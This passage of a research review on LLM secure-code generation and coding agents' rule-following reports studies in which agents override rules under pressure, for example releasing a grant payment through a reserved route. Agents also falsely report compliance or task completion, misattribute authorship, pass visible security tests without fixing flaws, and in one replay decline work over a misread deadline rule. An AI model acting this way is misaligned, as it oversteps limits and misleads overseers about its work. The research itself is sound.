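A random ranker would leave the rate at 30% no matter how many versions the model wrote, so the whole gain comes from the check.

Kadam used best-of-n as the baseline in a large re-evaluation in October 2026. The ranker discarded versions that failed the example tests visible in the task, then ranked the rest by how many problems three analyzers found, giving some kinds of problem more weight. It had no access to the hidden tests that decided the score.

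The main experiment compared ten techniques on four models, with the same limit on calls. The table shows some of the results at four calls. "Security instruction" is a prompt that asks for secure code, and the retrieved guidance consists of style rules and secure examples. In the analyzer loop, the model revises its code in response to warnings. The trained model went through reinforcement learning that rewarded code that passed its tests and drew no warnings. The instruction, the retrieved guidance and the trained model all used the same sampling and ranking as best-of-4, so their rows show what each one adds to best-of-4.

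| Method | Claude Opus 5.5: CWEval | Claude Opus 5.5: BaxBench | Gemma 4 31B: CWEval | Gemma 4 31B: BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 74.9% | 58.5% | 49.5% | 33.0% |
| Security instruction | 66.9% | 55.1% | 58.9% | 36.1% |
| Retrieved guidance | 74.8% | 62.8% | 50.4% | 39.2% |
| Analyzer loop | 79.9% | 61.5% | 56.3% | 38.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | not available | not available | 56.2% | 38.2% |
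| Best-of-4 | 78.2% | 60.5% | 55.4% | 40.1% |

All the figures are secure-pass@1. Comparisons with best-of-4 have an uncertainty of plus or minus 4 to 7 points. On these two benchmarks, no technique was significantly better than best-of-4 on any of the four models. The security instruction was significantly worse than best-of-4 in four of eight comparisons.

That last result conflicts with Sun and colleagues' experiment, in which a one-sentence reminder substantially helped three agents on similar back ends. Their agents could inspect and revise their work over many steps, while Kadam's models mostly wrote each program in a single call. An instruction may be more useful to an agent that can act on it more than once.

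The analyzer loop and reinforcement learning beat best-of-4 when analyzers scored the code. On another set of Python tasks, 14% of Opus's programs had a security warning after the analyzer loop, compared with 31% for best-of-4. The same methods had no clear advantage against real attacks, so fewer warnings do not prove that code is safer.

### Sixty-six techniques against the same baseline

Kadam then tested 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. They included the most cited techniques in each family and recent ones with the largest reported gains, and 29 were designed for security. Kadam ran each one as its developers had described, with at most 16 calls per task. Best-of-n used about four calls per task.

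Of the 66 techniques, 51 improved the quality they aimed at compared with a single attempt. Only CodeChain, which aims to make code easier to maintain, beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error. Another 22 did worse than best-of-n, and the remaining 43 showed no clear difference. With 66 comparisons, about two techniques would appear to beat best-of-n by chance even if none had any advantage.

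The security techniques again scored better on an analyzer than on tests. Compared with best-of-n, 23 of the 29 led to fewer warnings from a rule-based detector, but only 6 had a higher secure-pass@1 on CWEval's tests, and most such differences are within the margin of error.

These results cast doubt on studies that compared a resource-intensive technique with a single attempt, but they do not show that the techniques are useless. The margin of error on CWEval is about six points, so many real gains of four or five points would have gone unnoticed.

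The count is also unfair to training because most of the trained models made one call per task, while the baseline made four. None of the ten training techniques beat that baseline on every measure of the technique's target, even before allowing for the margin of error. Three did when the baseline had only two calls. A company that serves millions of requests may well prefer to pay for training once rather than for extra attempts on every request.

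Kadam matched the number of calls but not the amount of text, so the compute used may still have differed. A call that includes retrieved examples has a longer prompt, and a critic's reply may be shorter than a whole program.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns agents in real projects. Kadam ran the ten main techniques on 113 repository tasks, but measured only whether the code worked, not whether it was secure. Opus solved 75% of the tasks in a single run, 72% with best-of-4 and 66% with the analyzer loop. A method that halved the warnings on short programs therefore made the agent solve fewer tasks in a larger codebase. It remains unknown whether sampling and ranking would help an agent on tasks like those in SusVibes.

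### From analyzer warnings to security tests

Best-of-n changes neither the model's instructions nor its weights, so its strong results are good evidence that checking the output should be considered alongside prompting and training. But the gains are modest, since four attempts instead of one on BaxBench added 2 points for Opus and about 7 for the three open models.

By the formula, choosing from four attempts would give Gemma a success rate of about 93% on CWEval if the attempts were independent and the ranker perfect. The actual rate was 55%, probably because a model that overlooks a danger once will often overlook it again, and an analyzer may not recognise the version that avoids it. With a weak ranker, extra attempts can lower the score because they include more programs that look clean but fail. Gemma's score on CWEval fell when it made more than four attempts, although Opus reached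 86% with sixteen.

Security tests offer a more direct check than warnings. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes SecTDD, a system for studying what happens when a model is given these tests as it works. The model can read the tests before it writes code, as a precise statement of what the code must withstand. It can also write the code first, then receive a report of the tests that failed and try again. To separate the effects of these two approaches, the researchers compared different kinds of feedback on the same first draft.

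A model that has seen the tests may pass them without fixing the underlying flaw, for instance by deleting every `../` from the file name on the download page. SecTDD therefore also uses hidden tests, which run once, after the model has stopped. Feedback from the visible tests helped repair some of the failed programs but left others broken or insecure. No form of feedback was best on every benchmark.

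Repairs can also undo earlier work, as self-criticism did. To prevent this, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) proposes accepting a repair only if the functional or the security test score improves and neither falls. The system generates both sets of tests before the code and then freezes them, so the model cannot weaken a test that its code fails. The rule would reject PromSec's crashing function if the tests cover ordinary requests. But if the same model writes the code and the tests, it may miss the same danger in both.

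Checks also work only if the agent produces at least one good attempt. In the formula, if p is zero, the success rate is zero for any number of attempts. In the PRECEPT experiments, none of Codex's attempts at the ten tasks about resource limits was secure until a rewritten principle specified where the limit belonged, so no ranker could have found a secure version before then. A written principle can make a good version possible, and a test can then reject the attempts that don't follow the principle.

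Tests and written rules both depend on someone having thought of the danger, and when the danger is specific to one project, the same people could write either.

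## Do models lack security knowledge or fail to apply it?

A model that writes the unsafe download page may never have learned that `../` leads out of a folder, or it may have learned this and still left out the check. Missing knowledge has to be supplied through retrieved documents, detailed rules or further training. If the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, a list of general principles only repeats what the model could already state. The model then needs a trigger, which could be a cue that ties the principle to the code at hand or a habit from training that works without a cue.

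For common flaws, the evidence mostly suggests that models have the relevant security knowledge but fail to apply it. However, "knowing" a principle can mean answering questions about it, spotting a violation in finished code, or repairing the violation once a test exposes it. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately.

### Questions about secure coding

In their survey, Patir and colleagues tested models' security knowledge separately from the code they write. They started from 456 published rules: 218 OWASP practices and 238 rules from the CERT standards for C and C++. One language model turned the rules into questions with fixed answers, and another discarded faulty questions, leaving 6,382. The questions cover what a rule says, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it, and whether it applies in a given situation. One describes a program that returns another user's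 profile without checking permissions, and the model has to decide whether the cause is unsanitised input or a missing authorization check.

The four main models (Qwen2.5-14B, its SafeCoder and PurpCode versions, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) scored 93.7 to 96.5% on the OWASP questions and 86.2 to 91.1% on the CERT ones. On the C and C++ rules, every model did worst at explaining why a violation is dangerous. Security training did not raise the scores. The SafeCoder version stayed within a point of the original model, and the PurpCode version, which had trained on written rules, scored slightly lower on OWASP. Any change this training makes to a model's code therefore doesn't seem to come from teaching it the principles.

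These scores probably overstate what a model brings to a coding task, because a question about authorization prompts the model to consider it, while a request for a download page does not. The test also can't distinguish very good models from perfect ones, because a person who checked 100 of the questions found the official answer correct for only 93.

Patir and colleagues use the term "knowledge-actuation gap" for the difference between stating a principle correctly and writing code that follows it. They calculate the gap by subtracting secure-pass@1 from the score on the questions, and it averages 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench. Part of the gap has little to do with security, because code that doesn't work also lowers secure-pass@1. On BaxBench, for example, Qwen2.5-14B rarely produced a working back end.

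GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's results are a better sign that knowledge is not the main limit. The model scored 92.3% on the questions, and the Codex harness shrank the gap on CWEval from about 32 points to less than one without changing the model's weights.

Knowledge still matters to some extent. Across ten models, those that scored higher on the questions tended to write more working, secure code. The rank correlation was 0.71 on CWEval and 0.63 on BaxBench (1 would mean the two rankings match exactly). The BaxBench correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. A third correlation, 0.75, covers 18 combinations of model, method and benchmark, but these include only four distinct knowledge scores.

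Much of the correlation comes from the three models with the lowest knowledge scores. Among the seven that scored above 90% on the questions, the correlation on CWEval is only about 0.14. GPT-5-Nano and Qwen2.5-14B scored almost the same on the questions, 90.5% and 90.6%, but their secure-pass@1 on BaxBench was 34.9% and 3.8%. A model with very little security knowledge will probably write insecure code, but above a certain level of knowledge, other abilities seem to matter more.

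### Four outcomes for working code

Patir and colleagues also checked whether working code carried out the relevant principles. For each attack in the two benchmarks, language models listed the combinations of principles that would be enough to block it. Two models then judged whether the code carried out every principle in at least one combination, and a third settled their disagreements. Comparing these verdicts with the security tests gives four outcomes:

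| Outcome | Attack blocked? | Principle carried out? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principled success | Yes | Yes | A login function passes the user name and password to the database separately from the query |
| Secure by other means | Yes | No | The code checks that a file's final path stays inside the destination folder, a defence the list did not include |
| Compliant but vulnerable | No | Yes | The code validates text for a response header, but checks only that it is valid UTF-8 |
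| Not applied | No | No | The code puts a visitor's text into a web page without escaping it |

Principled success was the most common outcome. Code was secure by other means in 1,100 cases and compliant but vulnerable in 287. The 1,100 cases are better evidence about the list than about the models, since keeping the path inside the folder is a good defence against path traversal. In a human check of 100 cases, the judge's verdicts were right about 82% of the time.

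In the header example, the SafeCoder model followed the principle of validating input but still left the flaw. Its code checked that the input was valid UTF-8, which allows line breaks. In a web response, a line break ends one header and starts the next, so an attacker who can insert a line break can add a header that sets a cookie. Reminding the model of the principle would not have helped, because it lacked, or failed to apply, knowledge of why line breaks are dangerous in headers. On the C and C++ rules, explaining dangers was also what the models did worst.

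The example of unescaped text seems more like a failure to apply knowledge than a lack of it, because the same model can explain escaping when asked. But the questions cover general principles, and Patir and colleagues did not ask each model about the specific danger in the code it got wrong.

### Recognising a flaw in its own code

Asking a model to review its own code comes closer to such a test, and when Sun and colleagues did this, their agents usually found the bug. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) report a similar result for five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a solver, a program that searches for inputs meeting a set of mathematical conditions, to prove that 89 of the models' programs contained a flaw. When the models reviewed their own programs, they correctly identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable.

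The most common flaw was in C code such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for n integers. If n is large enough, the multiplication overflows to a small number, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. Blain and Noiseux repeated their 50 tasks with an instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and the memory-allocation tasks barely changed. The models could often spot this flaw in review, but they kept writing it even when the prompt warned against it. Blain and Noiseux suspect that models learned to write these allocations without an overflow check from public C code, where the flaw is common.

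The review test is easier than it looks because it contained only vulnerable programs. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%, and one of the five models did get all of its programs right. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company whose tool they used to find the flaws. Asking for a security review is a strong cue, so the result shows that a model can often recognise a flaw when told to look for one, but not that it would anticipate the flaw while building a feature.

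Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for this knowledge inside six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. They showed each model a safe and an unsafe version of the same code, labelled A and B, and recorded its internal activations when the answer was the safe version and when it was the unsafe one. The average difference gives a direction associated with security:

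v = mean(a_safe) − mean(a_unsafe),

where a stands for the activations at one layer of the model. Llama 3.1 8B's activations at a middle layer matched this direction on code that hashed passwords safely, and pointed the opposite way on code that used the outdated hash function MD5.

The direction also affects what the model writes. When Wendlinger and colleagues added v to Llama's activations, the model kept a visitor's input separate from a database command. When they subtracted v, it joined the two into one string, which allows SQL injection. They conclude that models are often "aware" of flaws as they write them. The experiments show that the model's internal state contains information about security that its normal output does not fully use. But the training pairs contained textbook flaws, and a signal that responds to MD5 may not respond to a missing permission check, because there is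 no suspicious code to detect.

### Repairing a flaw and then repeating it

In the preliminary study for PRECEPT, Guo and colleagues tested whether an agent that has repaired a flaw avoids it afterwards. They built 14 sequences of short Python tasks. Each sequence began with a task on which Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running Qwen3.6, had written working but insecure code. The agent then saw the failing security tests, but not the name of the weakness, and tried to repair its code. After zero, three or six unrelated tasks, it received a variant of the original problem and a different problem, both with the same type of weakness.

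The agents repaired 85.7% of the flaws without breaking the code, so they could usually write the secure version. But repairing a flaw made almost no difference to whether they introduced the same type of flaw when later tasks came in a new session. They did so in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

Keeping the repair in the same conversation reduced how often the flaw appeared in variants of the original problem, from 36.7% of runs to between 14 and 17%. It did not reduce the rate on different problems with the same weakness.

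No agent saved the lesson without being asked, although their memory features were on. When asked, they wrote a note in 28 of 36 cases, and the notes helped about as much as keeping the conversation. However, nearly half of the notes described the lesson in terms of the original task's functions or data fields. An agent may therefore know how to fix a flaw in one function without treating the fix as a rule for similar code.

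The high repair rate does not prove that the agents understood the danger beforehand. The failing tests showed them the input, the expected result and what their code had done instead, so the agents may have learned about the danger from the tests rather than only being reminded of it.

### A ladder of guidance

Guo and colleagues then gave the agents progressively more specific guidance on the later tasks, with no earlier repair to learn from. The table paraphrases the guidance at each level for a task that stores users' data in a cache, where an attacker could fill the memory by storing too much. The rates, averaged over all the later tasks, count runs whose code worked but had the flaw.

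| Guidance | Content for the cache task | Working but vulnerable | Clearly better than no guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5% | |
| One-line reminder | Follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities | 25.3% | No |
| All 218 OWASP principles | The whole list | 24.2% | No |
| Relevant OWASP principles only | Check the range and length of data, and shorten long input | 23.3% | No |
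| Principle restated for the class of code | When adding a caller's data to a shared store, limit the number and size of entries, but store acceptable data as before | 16.7% | Yes |
| Guidance for the task itself | Store the data only if the cache and the data are both below a fixed maximum size | 6.9% | Yes |
| Description of the correct fix | The same, with limits of 10,000 entries and 1,000 items | 8.1% | Yes |

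"Clearly better" means that the 95% confidence interval for the improvement lies entirely above zero. Each level was compared only with no guidance, so we can't conclude from the table that the restated principle beats the relevant OWASP entries. Those entries were hand-picked, so the agents didn't have to find them in a long list, but they still had no measurable effect. The agents improved measurably only when the text identified the kind of code and what to check there.

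Guo and colleagues conclude that "the knowledge exists; it is not activated". The ladder is consistent with this, but each step from general to specific adds information as well as telling the agent where a principle applies. For example, "validate data length" doesn't include the requirement that a shared store limit its number of entries. An agent that adds the limit after reading the restated principle may have been reminded of this requirement or may have learned it from the restatement.

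The published OWASP list also had gaps. One model judged that a principle on the list directly addressed the flaw in 19 of the 27 later tasks. In the other eight, an agent could have followed the list and still had no specific advice about the flaw.

Task-specific guidance partly gives away the answer. For the cache, the guidance is to add a limit that the request never mentioned, so it effectively supplies a missing requirement. Guo and colleagues use such guidance only as a reference point. Its low failure rate shows that the agents can usually implement the defence once they know what it is, but not that a better reminder would have led them to think of it.

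The ladder results also come from only one mid-sized open model on short Python tasks, and the sequences came from the problems that all three agents failed most often. The size of each step could be quite different for a stronger model or for ordinary work.

### Naming the weakness in real projects

Zhao and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test on SusVibes, using SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Every run included a general security reminder. In one condition, the agent also read descriptions of all 79 weakness types in the benchmark, chose the most relevant ones and kept them in mind as it worked. In another, the prompt supplied the correct weakness type.

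| Guidance | Works | Works and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Reminder and self-chosen weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Reminder and the true weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Both additions made working code somewhat more likely to be secure, but the gains amount to five or six more tasks out of 186. When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it produced 13 fewer working solutions. The extra step may have distracted it, or it may have focused on security and neglected the feature. Because every run included the reminder, the experiment cannot show whether the reminder helped.

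The agent's choices test the missing-knowledge explanation more directly. It picked an average of 7.2 weakness types per task, though most tasks had only one. When its code worked but was insecure, its choices included 56% of the true weakness types, compared with 67% when the code was secure. So in many of the failures, the agent had identified the right weakness in advance and still written it into the code. In the other failures, it had missed the weakness even with a complete list to choose from.

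Agents given the true CWE type did not have to identify the danger themselves, yet nearly three quarters of their working code was still vulnerable. A CWE type describes what can go wrong, but not which value in the project to check or where to check it. This matches the ladder result, in which relevant but general principles had little effect.

In one SusVibes task, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro rebuilt the part of a library that restores a user's login session from a cookie. The code stored the maximum session age and read the session's start time, but never compared them to check whether the session had expired, so a cookie stolen months earlier would still work.

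### What a trigger has to contain

If models usually have the security knowledge, a short description of the risk should be enough for them to write secure code, without an example to follow. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) builds on this idea. In its system, BRACE, one language model identifies the weaknesses a task is likely to invite and checks them against a fixed catalogue. The model that writes the code must then supply the defence itself. The paper reports tests on twelve models, half of them commercial, and interprets the results as evidence that models can write secure code but do not reliably do so unless prompted about the risk.

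In the SusVibes runs, however, naming the true weakness helped only a little. This is probably because an agent in a large project has to find the right place for the defence, while a short task has few places where it could go. The PRECEPT experiment on SusVibes suggested that the agent may also need to know the project's own rules, such as the permissions in the Wagtail publishing system.

C programming may be another exception. Models explained the dangers behind C and C++ rules less well than other aspects of those rules, and in Blain and Noiseux's experiment an explicit warning did not get models to guard memory allocations. For flaws like these, training on many examples of guarded code might work better than a reminder, because the model has to overcome a habit it learned from public code.

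Stronger models may need less detailed triggers. The one-line reminder in the ladder had no measurable effect on the agents running Qwen3.6, but the same sentence helped all three of the newer agents that Sun and colleagues tested on back ends. The tasks also differed, so the model may not fully explain the different results. Running the full ladder with a frontier model would show how much of the detail is still necessary.

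## Do agents keep to written rules through a long task?

In the PRECEPT experiment on real repositories, Codex sometimes never opened its library of principles, and it made most of its edits long after it had last read one. Written rules can fail in several ways that need different remedies: the agent may never open a rule, follow it less as the work goes on, break it knowingly because it cannot finish the task otherwise, or apply it where it does harm.

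In real projects, agents follow written instructions more often than not. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,541 commits by coding agents in 268 repositories with the rules files that applied to them. A language model turned the instructions into scripts that check a commit for evidence of compliance. The researchers kept only scripts that passed enough test cases and were supported by an independently generated script. Agents followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. Consistent compliance doesn't prove an instruction had an effect, because the agent might have done the same thing without it.

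### Rules that agents never open

Agents load AGENTS.md automatically, but many projects keep their rules for contributors in other files. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents look for those rules. They gave four agents 106 issues from 49 open-source projects with rules on AI-generated contributions. The agents had to fix each issue and prepare a contribution. Depending on the project, the rule banned AI-generated contributions, required the agent to disclose AI help, required certain checks before submission, or reserved a step for a human.

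When an automatically loaded file did not already contain the rule, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Their compliance was therefore mostly default behavior. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 4%, although both rarely read the rule.

The researchers then tried three ways of drawing attention to the rule. The first was to add a sentence to AGENTS.md saying that contributions must comply with the project's AI policy. The second was to quote the rule in that file. In the third, an agent that had broken the rule received one message naming the violated clause and asking for a correction. The table gives the range across the four agents. Its last column includes runs that had complied without the message.

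| Rule | No help | General reminder | Rule quoted | Message after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI help | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Do not contribute AI work | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | no estimate | no estimate | 0–33% |

Quoting the rule made three of the four agents disclose AI help much more often, but it hardly changed how often they ran the checks, so failure to open the file explains only part of the problem. Agents ran nearly all the missing checks when they received a message after a violation. The message worked less well for disclosure because GPT-5.3-Codex often credited its work to another company's model.

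Agents refused to contribute in only 3 of 116 runs, even though a file they had loaded at the start quoted the ban on contributing. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs where a message asked it to withdraw. No agent left the reserved step to a human without prompting, and after the message only DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so, in 3 of 9 runs. With nine or ten runs per agent, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about a third.

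### Rules that fade as the work goes on

An automatically loaded file ensures that the agent receives a rule at least once. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested how well Claude Code then follows the rule in 1,650 sessions. The rules file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. In sessions without a rules file, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so it wrote the comment only because of the rule.

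McMillan found little support for common advice about how to arrange such a file. Compliance was between 60 and 68% at every file length from 25 to 500 lines, and between 62 and 68% wherever the rule appeared in the file. It was 64.1% when a second file contradicted the rule and 63.7% when it did not. The analysis gives evidence that length and contradiction had no effect within the tested range, but for position it only rules out differences of more than about six points.

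Marri, by contrast, reported better compliance when the model received fewer principles. Both results can be right, because McMillan lengthened the text around a single rule, while Marri changed the number of principles.

The amount of code the agent had already written made more difference. On average, each additional function multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.944. If the agent starts at 80% compliance, or odds of 4 to 1, then ten functions later the odds are

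4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25,

which corresponds to 69%.

That average combines very different patterns. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, compliance in component files, which hold the parts of a page, was 98% for the first three functions, 66% for the next twelve and 14% after that. When it added a login system, compliance in component files fell from 90% to 55% and then recovered to 84%. Compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout the dashboard task, so some of the apparent decline may depend on which kind of code the agent writes late in a task.

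In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. The agent still complied 55% of the time after that, so it hadn't simply forgotten the rule. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data, so the finding needs a planned replication.

Over a long task, agents may become less reliable at following prohibitions than at following requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models at different points in a conversation. Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. Many security rules are prohibitions, such as never revealing a password. A monitor that checks only for required actions would not detect when an agent starts breaking these rules.

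*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found a similar decline in rule-following by a chatbot that helps people reflect. The chatbot kept to a two-sentence limit in 82% of its replies early in a session and 62% after the fifteenth turn.

Agents follow some instructions well even in fairly long runs. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from projects with developer-written rules files. Agents used the Python package tool `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Claude Code took about 45 steps per task with these files. This average use doesn't measure how often an agent should have used the tool but didn't, which is closer to what McMillan measured.

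Following the files did not clearly make the agents more successful. Developer-written files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points, though this could be due to chance, and files written by language models lowered it by 2 points. Both kinds raised costs by roughly a fifth because the agents ran more tests and explored more of the project.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions: no project guidance, guidance in every prompt, and guidance that the agent could look up on demand. Claude Code solved between 53 and 56% of its tasks in each condition, and Codex between 53 and 59%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the attempts that nearly passed, Khatri found that the agents had lacked programming skill, not information about the project. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token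 before it expired, but it only retried after a failure.

The guidance did change how Claude Code worked on one project, where the guidance file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. The agent ran the whole suite 3.7 times per attempt without guidance, 2.4 times with the file in every prompt, and 1.7 times when it could look up the same text. This result is from only a handful of tasks. Neither study measured security, and following a security rule would not raise an agent's score on functional tests.

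### When finishing the task means breaking the rule

An agent that obeys a ban on AI contributions cannot deliver the fix its user asked for. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 97 workplace scenarios with similar conflicts, in jobs such as making payments, deleting data and deploying software. In every scenario, the agent can finish the job only by breaking a rule. To comply, it has to do part of the job, stop and report back.

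The rule appeared either in an internal document that the task pointed to or in the user's request. The researchers ran each task with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of instructions to see the task through and up to six automatic messages that sent the agent back to work when it stopped early.

| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
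|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The agents had almost always seen the rules they broke. In 98.3% of cases where an agent violated a document's rule under pressure, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled violations of this kind, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting.

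One task involved a research grant payment that needed two signatures and had only one. The rules reserved a special route in the payment system for payments that a bank had returned. Gemma 4 12B stopped twice because a signature was missing. After the second message telling it to continue, it noted what the special route was for and then used it to release the money. When the user stated the same rule in the request, it kept refusing to release the money through all six messages.

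The averages hide large differences between models. Under pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%, so the choice of model can matter as much as where the rule appears. The study included no closed models, and every scenario forced a conflict, so the rates don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

Agents' own reports are not a reliable way to catch violations. In 12 of the 20 violations by Gemma 4 26B that researchers examined, the agent ended by falsely reporting that it had followed the rules.

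Rules can also conflict with values that a model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a series of 12 coding requests, with a rule in AGENTS.md. Some rules put convenience or speed ahead of security, such as one that required the agent to write service passwords directly into the code to make testing easier. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule, for example citing a colleague's security review.

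GPT-5 mini drifted furthest from a rule that favoured speed, which was to rely on a stored login check instead of validating the user again. With comments in favour of security, it never broke the rule at the first request but broke it every time by the ninth. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured convenience or speed, the models mostly followed it. Privacy rules were followed less reliably, because Grok Code Fast 1 stopped following one when given comments emphasising how useful the raw data was.

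Each experiment had only ten runs per model. The comments also accumulated as the work went on, so the drift is not an effect of time alone. Some comments were supposedly from the legal department, and a human programmer might reasonably have followed them over an older rule. The direction of the drift is mostly reassuring for secure coding, but an attacker who can add comments to a project could invent a security concern to make an agent abandon a legitimate rule.

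### Rules that agents apply too widely

Obeying a rule can also break working software. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file and had them extend small web applications. One rule covered requests that a caller might send twice, such as payments. The application had to require a unique key with each such request, so that it could recognise a repeat and not charge the customer again. Another rule required the agents to implement exactly what each task asked and nothing else.

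Codex, running GPT-6.1-Sol, required the key for requests that the tasks had not mentioned, such as issuing credentials to a user. The hidden tests did not send a key, so the application rejected their requests. Codex passed an average of 99.0% of these tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it. The difference was under 2.5 points for each of the other agents. Codex scored 100% with a neutral file of about the same length, so the drop came from the content of the rules.

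In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests passed because it had written them for its stricter reading of the requirements. That reading was defensible, because the file told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. All 11 steps come from four applications in which the first mistake carried over into later steps, and Dhuri ran each task only once.

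Dhuri's checks found no real bugs of the kinds they covered, with or without the file, so the rules had nothing to improve and the experiment could reveal only the harm they did. A more precise rule might have avoided that harm by naming the requests that need a key and stating that others must work without one. PRECEPT's principles include this kind of information.

Rules can also stop being useful. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) studied a personal repository that three agent tools edited for six weeks. Whenever an agent made a mistake that might recur, the owner added a written rule or an automatic check. The rules grew from 4,921 to 15,122 words. Out-of-date documentation accounted for 48 of the 118 recorded failures, although 35 of those 48 were found in a single day of audits.

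Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five past failures with and without their fixes, three times each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks, and in three of them the old mistake did not return even without the fix. But only one of these three tasks tested whether the agent still needed a written rule. This is weak evidence that newer models no longer need old rules, though it suggests that projects should test their rules again when they change models.

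### Which rules agents follow

Agents comply more readily with rules that add a step than with rules that require restraint. They can disclose AI help or use a particular tool and still finish the job. Yang and colleagues found in their tests that agents almost never complied with bans or required handovers, and suggest that training never rewards coding agents for stopping.

But some rules still let the agent complete the task another way. An agent that may not write a password into the code, for example, can read it from an environment variable. Most secure-coding rules allow such an alternative, including the one for the download page, where visitors can still fetch their reports. The near-zero results come from rules that stop the agent from completing the request, so they probably overstate the risk for ordinary security rules.

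Agents can also obey a rule to stop. The repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied had a rule that agents should pause non-essential technical work when a deadline was close. During the replays, the agents used the current date, which made old deadlines look imminent, so Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined one of the five tasks in all six runs. It may have helped that the rule described exactly when to stop and made stopping the right outcome.

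Where a rule comes from also affects whether agents follow it. In Unfinished-Bench, moving a rule from a document into the user's request cut violations from about a third of runs to a twentieth. A rules file is an intermediate case, because the agent receives it automatically but the user may not mention it. No experiment here has tested the same restraint in all three places. Until one does, a developer who cares about a particular restraint should repeat it in the request.

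Task length is the hardest factor to assess. McMillan's sessions had a median of 14 turns, and the runs under pressure in Unfinished-Bench had a median of 41 tool calls. Codex's SusVibes runs in the PRECEPT experiment were more than twice as long. None of these studies followed an agent through a full day of work. Longer tasks also bring more code, text and obstacles, and most of the experiments don't separate these factors. Gamage separated the content of the added text from its length for two models, and found that content accounted for more of the decline than length did.

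### Repeating rules and checking the result

If an agent follows a rule less as a task goes on, the harness can repeat the rule. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that receives short reminders just before the model's next step. In early tests, the agent complied more when the reminders were user messages than when they were system messages, which fits the Unfinished-Bench result on the source of a rule. *Decision Context* (2026) recommends searching for relevant rules again as the work develops and adding them between tool calls. In its tests, agents followed short commands more consistently than descriptions of past corrections, and adding a reason to each rule did not help.

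Gamage found that a rule restored compliance without retraining when it was repeated before compliance began to drop. No one has yet shown this for security rules in long coding tasks. Dhuri planned to test a file whose rules were restated at every step but did not run that part of the experiment.

Repeating a rule seems unlikely to help when an agent knows the rule and breaks it to finish the job, as most of the agents in the Unfinished-Bench sample did. It could also make agents over-apply the rule more. For example, repeating the rule about unique keys might have encouraged Codex to require them in more places.

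Automatic checks don't depend on the agent remembering the rule. In one of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, the agent had to update several documents after adding a new feature. Without a check, it left a number out of date in all three runs. With a check, the system rejected the incomplete work and listed the errors, and the agent corrected them in both of the runs it completed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites ContextCov, which raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3% by turning written instructions into executable checks.

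*TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that creates such checks from a user's corrections. It selects the rules that apply to a new task, gives them to the agent and checks the agent's proposed actions, files or replies. When the system has too little evidence to judge compliance, it records the result as unknown.

Checks also make mistakes. One check in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and it missed a dangerous command when extra options changed its form.

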